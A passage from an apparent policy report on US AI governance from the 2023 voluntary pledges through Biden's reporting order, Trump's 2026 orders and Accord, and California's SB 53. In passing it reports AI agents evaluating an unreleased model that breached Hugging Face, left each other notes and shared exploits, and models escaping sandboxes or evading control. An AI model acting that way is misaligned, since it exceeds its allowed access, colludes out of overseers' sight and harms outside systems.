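Further notices are due on 15 July and 15 October. By October the developer has built the model and tested it for cyber capabilities but not for self-replication. It has to report the cyber results and any fixes it made. When Commerce asks about self-replication, the developer can truthfully answer that it ran no such test, and it would have complied with the rule. A signatory that released the same model without that test could still be accused of breaking pledge 1, if the pledge covered a model that powerful.

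If the developer then stops large-scale training and files its last notice of activity on 15 January, it must still confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it has nothing to report, ending on 15 October of the following year. These confirmations would have helped Commerce notice if a company resumed training without reporting it.

The developer's wilful refusal to answer the questions would be a crime under the Defense Production Act, but the security failures and missing tests that an honest answer revealed would not be. Officials could have used such an answer to pressure the company or to decide against buying its model, but the rule gave them no power to make the company change anything.

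### Watermarking

Pledge 5, on marking AI-generated audio and images, did not become a duty for companies at all. Section 4.5 of the order instead set out a sequence of tasks for the government:

1. Within 240 days, Commerce would report on existing tools for tracing where content came from, labelling AI-generated content and detecting it.
2. Within another 180 days, it would turn this into guidance.
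3. Within 180 days after that, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, would tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they produce or publish.

The order also asked the council that writes federal procurement rules to consider taking the guidance into account. That could have affected companies selling to the government, but only through their contracts and only if the council acted.

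If each agency had taken all the time the order allowed, the instructions on federal content would have come in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order. Even then, a developer could have released an image generator that didn't watermark its images. The stated purpose of the instructions was to strengthen public confidence in official government content, a much narrower aim than helping people recognise AI-generated content from any source.

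### Could a defence-supply law support AI safety reports?

Critics attacked section 4.2 before its first deadline. Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Politico there was "not a national emergency" on AI. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the reporting requirement an overreach and a violation of developers' privacy and property rights.

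Rounds's objection is legally weak because section 4555 does not require an emergency. Elsewhere the act refers to meeting defence requirements in peacetime as well as in emergencies, in a passage that Mehra quotes in her own case against the order. The Institute for Law & AI also considered the emergency argument legally dubious.

Mehra's main argument, which is more substantial, is that Biden collected information for a purpose the Defense Production Act does not cover. Section 4555 allows the president to collect information only for administering the act, which she reads as a tool for making sure that critical goods are available for defence. Past presidents used it for weapons, minerals, energy and vaccines. She writes that AI was not in short supply and that the order was concerned with ethics, bias and other general harms. In her view, Biden was collecting the information to prepare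 for future regulation of AI.

Commerce answered this in its September 2024 notice by connecting each kind of report to defence supply:

- **Training plans.** Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government had to know which companies were building such models in order to judge whether to stimulate more development.
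- **Safety tests.** An unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, so the government needed to know how developers had tested their models.
- **Security measures.** Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model that the military depended on.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** Adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, and the government needed to know whether to invest in countermeasures.

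The argument about training plans is close to the traditional use of the act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the government might fund model development based on the data. The arguments about reliability and security also seem sound, since any buyer of military equipment would want to know whether its components work and whether an enemy can tamper with them.

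The last argument is more strained, because whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a biological weapon has little to do with whether the army can buy good software. Commerce answered that the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger. By that reasoning, the government could use the act to collect information about almost any dangerous technology.

The stated purpose of the reports in Section 4.2 is to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure, and the section doesn't mention bias. Mehra instead quotes the order's opening sections on discrimination, content labelling and job displacement as though they were the reasons for the reports. She also describes Section 4.2 as imposing testing requirements, but it required companies only to report on tests.

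The parties also disagreed about what "national defense" means. Mehra argues that Congress confined the term to tangible areas such as military production, energy, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. But Nicastro (2024) told a House committee that Congress has broadened the definition over time, and the act's definition of critical infrastructure explicitly includes computer-based systems. Mehra accepts that some people would count advanced AI as critical infrastructure, but she thinks the act's history weighs against this view.

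Mehra offers two further grounds on which a court might have struck the requirement down. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear connection between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine also makes judges reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old or general statutes, though she admits that courts have traditionally applied it to agency regulations. The doctrine concerns powers of extraordinary economic or political significance, so it also seems unlikely to cover a reporting duty for at most 15 companies.

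The Institute for Law & AI was sceptical of the critics, but it noted that Commerce wanted reports indefinitely, which may have been the main legal weakness. Commerce had normally used section 4555 for one-off surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. President George H.W. Bush remarked in 1992 that using the power to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners. His comment has no legal force, but it shows that even limited surveys were once controversial. The January 2024 survey therefore probably had a firmer legal basis than the proposed rule, which included quarterly reports and an open-ended fourth category. No company had challenged section 4.2 in court when the Institute wrote its memo.

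Mehra objected to only some uses of the act on AI developers. She thought courts would probably accept an order requiring companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggested that a president could require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks. That would be a duty to act, and so more demanding than anything in section 4.2.

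Revoking the order did not remove the power behind it. Congress extended the act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and under section 4555 the information power lasts for two years after the act expires. That October, the administration announced plans to use the act to boost fuel production, as reported in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

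Biden's use of the act may also have made it easier for a later administration to apply it to AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which would have been far more coercive than Biden's reporting requirement. But he noted that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not cover AI at all.

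## Federal policy after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded dozens of other Biden-era orders. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor any agency had replaced it with a general requirement that AI developers test their models, secure their weights or report on either. Federal policy relied mostly on requests and promises. The main exception came in June 2026, when the government made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

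### What ended and what survived

The revocation removed the instruction for the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers. This had a limited effect on companies because Commerce had completed only its January 2024 survey, and the rule on quarterly reports was still a draft and not yet binding.

It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the draft or just stopped working on it. Either way, companies have no duty to report. Commerce would struggle to revive the draft as written, because the draft took its list of reporting subjects from section 4.2 of the revoked order. An administration that wanted such reports would probably start again under the Defense Production Act.

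Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, survived the review, but Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its name may have changed again since then. The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

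The body also continued to test models under agreements with their developers. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported that by mid-2026 the body had agreements with major developers to check models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

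This is probably the most useful federal remnant of pledge 1, since government specialists test the models themselves instead of reading a company's account of its own tests. But a developer can decline to sign an agreement. The Congressional Research Service noted that the early agreements did not include some frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the testing.

### The export rule on model weights

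A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a binding rule on model weights, the subject of pledge 3. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, mostly concerned exports of advanced chips. It also required companies to get a licence to export the weights of some models.

The rule covered models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. It exempted many transfers to companies based in the United States or a group of close allies. For most other destinations, Commerce would generally have refused a licence.

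The export rule and pledge 3 overlapped only partly. Pledge 3 aimed to prevent theft and leaks, whereas the rule mainly restricted what a company could deliberately send abroad. A developer with poor security could have complied with the basic licensing requirement by keeping its weights in the country. A developer moving its weights abroad would have had to get permission or meet the conditions of an exemption, and disclosing the transfer would not have been enough.

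The penalties were also much heavier than those for violating Biden's reporting requirement. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with maximums of $10,000 and one year under the Defense Production Act.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The weights provisions therefore never took practical effect, and pledge 3 remained voluntary at the federal level.

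### Executive Order 14409 and early access to models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. By then developers had built models that could find thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and officials worried that attackers would get hold of these models. Davis Wright Tremaine called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Less than two weeks before signing it, he had declined to sign a nearly identical version, citing concerns about stifling innovation. The only substantive difference was that the earlier version gave the government 90 days of early access to a model, while the signed order allows up to 30.

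The access arrangement has three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government may work together to choose which partners get the model early.

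The order expressly rejects any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It creates no duty in this report's sense of the word, because developers can refuse access without violating the order.

Trump's order also differs from Biden's in using a secret capability test to pick out models, instead of a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. This makes it harder for developers to predict, before they train a model, whether the order will cover it. The test measures something closer to the actual danger and can catch a small model with unusual hacking skills, but outsiders cannot check whether officials are applying its threshold consistently.

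The tests cover only one of the five subjects in pledge 1. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift from AI safety (models behaving in line with human values) to protecting systems from threats such as cyberattacks.

The order's second main initiative is an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which the Treasury and three security bodies had to form by 2 July 2026. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate scans for software weaknesses, confirm what they find and distribute patches. This resembles the information sharing in pledge 2. But the clearinghouse, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, mostly covers flaws that AI can find in ordinary software, while pledge 2 dealt more with the AI models themselves, including the tricks people use to get around their safeguards.

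Participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary too, and its funding was uncertain in July. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and the order relied on existing appropriations.

A related presidential memorandum of 5 June comes closer to pledge 3. It directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing and technical support. The memorandum does not require companies to strengthen their own security.

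### An unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to write the framework for early access. On 4 August they presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that it was unclear whether the version under discussion was final.

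Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives these details:

- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition, according to one of her sources.
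- Developers should submit a model when it is as close as possible to being ready for launch.
- Several officials from across the administration, instead of a single agency, conduct the review.
- Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail.
- The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

Another reported provision would limit employees' access to models during the review. Nolan thinks "employees" means the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model. Pledge 1 did not restrict internal use, since it linked testing to public releases.

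However, a review just before launch may come too late for some of the incidents that worried officials that summer. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of the AI company Hugging Face to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model in early May. The agents left each other notes in an internal software repository and shared partial exploits. If officials had received that model only when it was ready for launch, the agents would already have begun coordinating. The review could still help prevent attacks by customers after release.

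On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, criticised the secrecy and asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards and procedures. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

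The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. This spares their developers the delay of a review, but customers may start to prefer closed models that they regard as government-approved. The exclusion would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that most concern Washington, though Chinese developers seem unlikely to volunteer their models for American review anyway.

Critics disagree about whether the voluntary framework is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan he feared a "de facto licensing regime" that officials could run out of public view. Much depends on what happens to a developer that refuses, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that refusing could harm the developer.

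### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It does not name the model or cite a legal basis. In a more detailed account, Forlini writes that in June the government "effectively" took two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

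The legal basis therefore appears to have been export law rather than Executive Order 14409, which gives the government no power to block a release. The Institute for Law & AI had already listed the Export Administration Regulations, the rules Commerce uses to license exports, among the more promising existing powers over frontier AI. These rules allow Commerce to require a particular company to get a licence by notifying it directly, without first publishing a general regulation. It is unclear whether Commerce used that procedure against Anthropic.

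It is also unclear how the government applied export controls to a model that customers normally use over the internet. The abandoned 2025 rule concerned the transfer of weights, which customers do not receive when they ask a model a question. The government may have relied on a broader theory about providing controlled technology to foreigners, since any large online service has some foreign customers. Without the text of the directive, it is difficult to judge whether that theory would have survived in court.

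The suspension was the most coercive federal action against an AI developer in this period. It went well beyond Biden's order, which gave Commerce no power to stop a release. But it did not turn any of the 2023 pledges into a general rule. It applied to one company's models for a limited time, and other developers had no published requirements they could follow to avoid similar treatment.

The government's decision to take a competitor's models off the market probably made its request for early access more persuasive. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month. Both companies already had reasons to cooperate, so their conduct doesn't prove that they felt threatened. But a developer that had just seen a competitor lose access to the market would have had good reason to treat a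 voluntary review as close to an obligation.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after more companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six AI companies signed a new set of promises. The one-page text is titled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term, AI, with the new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

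Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord. All except Elon Musk's xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. Eleven other companies that signed the earlier pledges, including Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, did not sign the Accord.

The Accord describes four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

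1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
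3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the same controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The Accord says only that companies "should" establish these layers, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although some press reports described it as mandating them. It creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories do state at the end that they are committed to carrying out the steps, so the Accord is a promise as well as a recommendation. Trump called it "morally binding", which effectively concedes that it is not legally binding.

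The Accord is also much weaker on future law than the 2023 preface, which called binding obligations necessary. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). When Biden announced the earlier pledges, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation to follow. At the Accord's announcement, by contrast, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

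The Accord is firmer than the 2023 pledges on one point. The pledges included an expiry clause, whereas the Accord has none and commits the companies to their controls "regardless of whether this is required". A signatory would therefore find it harder to argue that a new law, perhaps a weaker one, had released it from the Accord.

### The Accord and the 2023 pledges compared

The two documents overlap much less than their similar origins suggest.

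| 2023 pledge | Closest promise in the Accord | What is missing or different |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, with an outside assessment of the controls | No explicit promise to red-team; radiological risks, self-replication and bias do not appear |
| 2. Information sharing | Regular meetings to develop standards and best practices | No promise to share information about risks or incidents with governments |
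| 3. Security of model weights | None specific to weights | The Accord aims to stop models from attacking others, not to stop others from stealing models |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | None | The outside auditor works with the company |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance data | None | The subject is absent |
| 6. Public reporting | None | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Monitoring of alignment, at most | Bias, privacy and the protection of children do not appear |
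| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | The subject is absent |

The Accord's first layer at least addresses models that reach into outside systems during training, which none of the 2023 pledges did. The Accord also assigns particular people inside the company to check the controls, which the 2023 text did only for limited subjects such as insider threats.

The Accord also gives outside experts a different job. Under pledge 1, independent experts helped test the model, so they might discover that it could help someone make a weapon. The Accord's auditor assesses whether the company's controls are operating as intended. Unless the auditor also questioned the design of those controls, it could approve badly designed ones that worked as intended. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the related objection that the Accord leaves companies free to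 define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

Others were more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw a path to a standard for self-regulation and called the framework "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the framework but told reporters it was only "a start".

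### Deadlines for the Accord

The September text had no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December 2026, after the companies met with its AI task force. Trump had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the task force, which also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The December list of companies includes SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

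Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

| Promise | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
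| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | January 2027 |

These promises are easier to check than most of the 2023 pledges, because an outsider can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they are less informative about whether its models are safe. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and release several models before the auditor reached a conclusion. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones.

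The promises remain voluntary. As with the 2023 pledges, the FTC could still treat a false statement about them as deception, for example if a company advertised an external auditor it had never hired.

### Attempts at binding federal law

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the Accord, opponents blocked the clearest attempt to replace these arrangements with legal duties. The bill, from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would have required developers to give the government access to models 45 days before release and to report incidents.

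The incident-reporting requirement in Warner's bill would have turned part of pledge 2 into a duty to disclose. The early-access requirement is related to pledge 1, but it would have let the government run tests without necessarily making developers run their own. Unlike the framework under Executive Order 14409, the bill would have required developers to hand over their models.

To see the difference, suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 February 2027 and wants to release it to everyone on 10 March.

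- **Under Executive Order 14409**, it could give the government the full 30 days by handing over the model by 8 February, or it could decline.
- **Under the Accord**, its auditor should assess its controls at some point, but the developer could release the model on 10 March whether or not the auditor had finished.
- **Under Warner's 45-day rule**, it would have had to hand over the model by 24 January, before it was finished. If it waited until 1 February, it could not have released the model until 18 March.

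Biden's proposed reporting rule would also have allowed the release on 10 March, as long as the developer answered Commerce's questions on time. So Warner's bill would have been the only one of the four with a mandatory waiting period. Eight extra days is a modest delay here, but it would matter much more to a developer that updates its models every few weeks if each update counted as a new release.

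Other members of Congress have proposed the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would instead create a federal framework for frontier AI under civilian leadership. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The choice of agency affects the scope of oversight as well as its secrecy. An intelligence agency has expertise in hacking but less reason to examine discrimination or children's safety, which the 2023 pledges also covered.

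The Congressional Research Service identifies two more proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft in July, would outline frameworks for transparency, assessment, and security testing of frontier models.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The idea comes from the rules for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would verify the safeguards from inside the companies, much as federal supervisors already work inside large banks. The plan would come closer to a duty to act than Warner's two requirements, since the government would decide which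 protections a dangerous model needed. It would also depend on officials' ability to measure hazards that change with every new model, which is much harder than sorting nuclear facilities by the material they hold.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

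## California's SB 53

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act turned parts of pledges 1, 2, 3 and 6 into disclosure requirements.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. That bill, SB 1047, would mostly have imposed duties to act. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Developers would also have had to undergo annual outside audits of their safety practices and maintain a kill switch. A 2024 California Assembly committee analysis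 describes a version in which a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the risk assessments.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom about the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the most expensive and large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 to follow that approach.

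The kill switch is one example of how the requirements shrank. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep one. According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 committee amendment to SB 53 would have required them to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The final act does not mention shutting models down. It still covers only the largest models, a feature Newsom had criticised in SB 1047.

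### Who must comply

The act applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model above the 10^26 threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a big company can qualify. The July 2025 version set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

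| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Transparency report on a new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following the framework |
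| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The state attorney general might still be able to use California's general ban on unlawful business practices against it.

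The maximum penalty for a large frontier developer is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. A court sets the amount according to the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

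- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

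This list is much narrower than the five subjects in pledge 1. It adds nuclear weapons, but its cyber item covers only attacks that a model carries out more or less by itself. Pledge 1 also covered a more ordinary kind of misuse, in which models help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Self-replication would count only if it led to one of the listed harms, for instance through a model evading control. The list omits bias and discrimination.

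### The framework and the reports

Legislators explained their reasoning in findings at the start of the act. In finding (l), they acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily made it an "industry best practice" to write, use and publish frontier AI frameworks. But they found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. Wang and colleagues had found similar unevenness in public reporting under pledge 6, though finding (l) is about the frameworks, which none of the eight pledges mentioned.

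According to AGORA's copy of the act, the framework has to describe a large frontier developer's approach to ten matters, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
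- the security of unreleased model weights;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. The last item goes beyond the 2023 pledges, which linked testing to public releases.

Each transparency report covers a particular model, and the developer must publish it by the day it deploys that model. Any frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in an existing document such as a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why,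 as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The developer can propose a reasonable alternative to the standard three-month schedule for its confidential summaries of internal risk. It has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and the act sets no minimum for these. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule rewards companies for assessing risks less rigorously or skipping assessments.

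### The pledges, clause by clause

| Pledge | Clause of SB 53 | What the law requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 22757.12(a)(2) and (a)(5) | Describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators | Duty to disclose |
| 2. Information sharing | 22757.12(d) and 22757.13(c) | Send the state incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Duty to disclose |
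| 3. Security of model weights | 22757.12(a)(7) | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | Duty to disclose |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | None | Nothing | No duty |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance data | None; a separate California law covers labelling | Nothing | No duty |
| 6. Public reporting | 22757.12(c) | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Duty to disclose |
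| 7. Research on societal risks | None | Nothing | No duty |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | Nothing | No duty |

Pledge 3 is still recognisable in clause (a)(7), which covers "internal or external parties" much as the pledge covered insider threats and theft, but the clause names none of the pledge's particular measures. Pledge 1's commitment to outside testing also became weaker. The companies had promised that independent experts would take part, but SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach to using them, and that approach could probably be very modest.

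On pledge 2, the act requires companies to share information with the state but not with each other. They also do not have to report attempts to get around their safeguards unless the attempts lead to a critical safety incident.

Pledge 6 fared best under SB 53 because the companies had promised to publish reports and the law requires disclosure. The law is firmer than the pledge on timing, and it applies to every new frontier model, whereas the July signatories promised reports only on models more powerful than the industry's best. But large developers have to report test results only for catastrophic risks, and they can leave out a model's effects on fairness and most of its limitations.

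The act also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that would serve some of the aims of pledge 8. The state is responsible for this work, and the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### What gives the disclosures legal force

SB 53 requires developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish and bans misleading statements, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without these rules, a developer could meet the duty to describe its safety practices by publishing a reassuring document and then ignoring it.

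These rules are much stronger than the consumer protection law that applied to the original pledges. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, California can seek a penalty the first time a large developer departs from its own framework, even if no customer has read it.

The law's effect depends on what each developer wrote in its framework. Suppose one company commits to having an outside laboratory test every new frontier model, before deployment, for its ability to help with biological weapons. If the company releases a model without that test, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor that wrote that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate" can release a similar model untested and probably still comply. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, although customers, journalists and legislators can see when a framework is vague.

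### A theft that nobody has to report

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

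SB 53 defines a critical safety incident very narrowly. If an engineer copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model and sold them to a criminal group, the theft would not qualify as long as nobody had been harmed.

| Type of critical safety incident | Does the theft qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or copying of model weights that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is hurt |
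| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because the model has not helped with a weapon, attacked anything or evaded control |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No, because it was a person who deceived the developer |

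A developer does not have to report a theft of model weights that injures no one, even if the weights cost more than $1 billion to produce, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. If the criminals later used the model to injure someone, the duty to report would begin when the developer discovered that they had done so.

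The theft might still reveal a violation if the engineer had access that the company's framework ruled out. But the attorney general would have to learn of the theft some other way.

The gap dates from the last weeks of drafting. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists amendments that limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The reporter Jason Winshell blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the law (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025). The act's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of an incident, which also includes thefts of weights that cause property damage. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not create a duty to report.

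Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. Their case is strong, because reporting puts very little burden on a developer, and the state could do much more about stolen weights before someone used them.

### Whistleblowers

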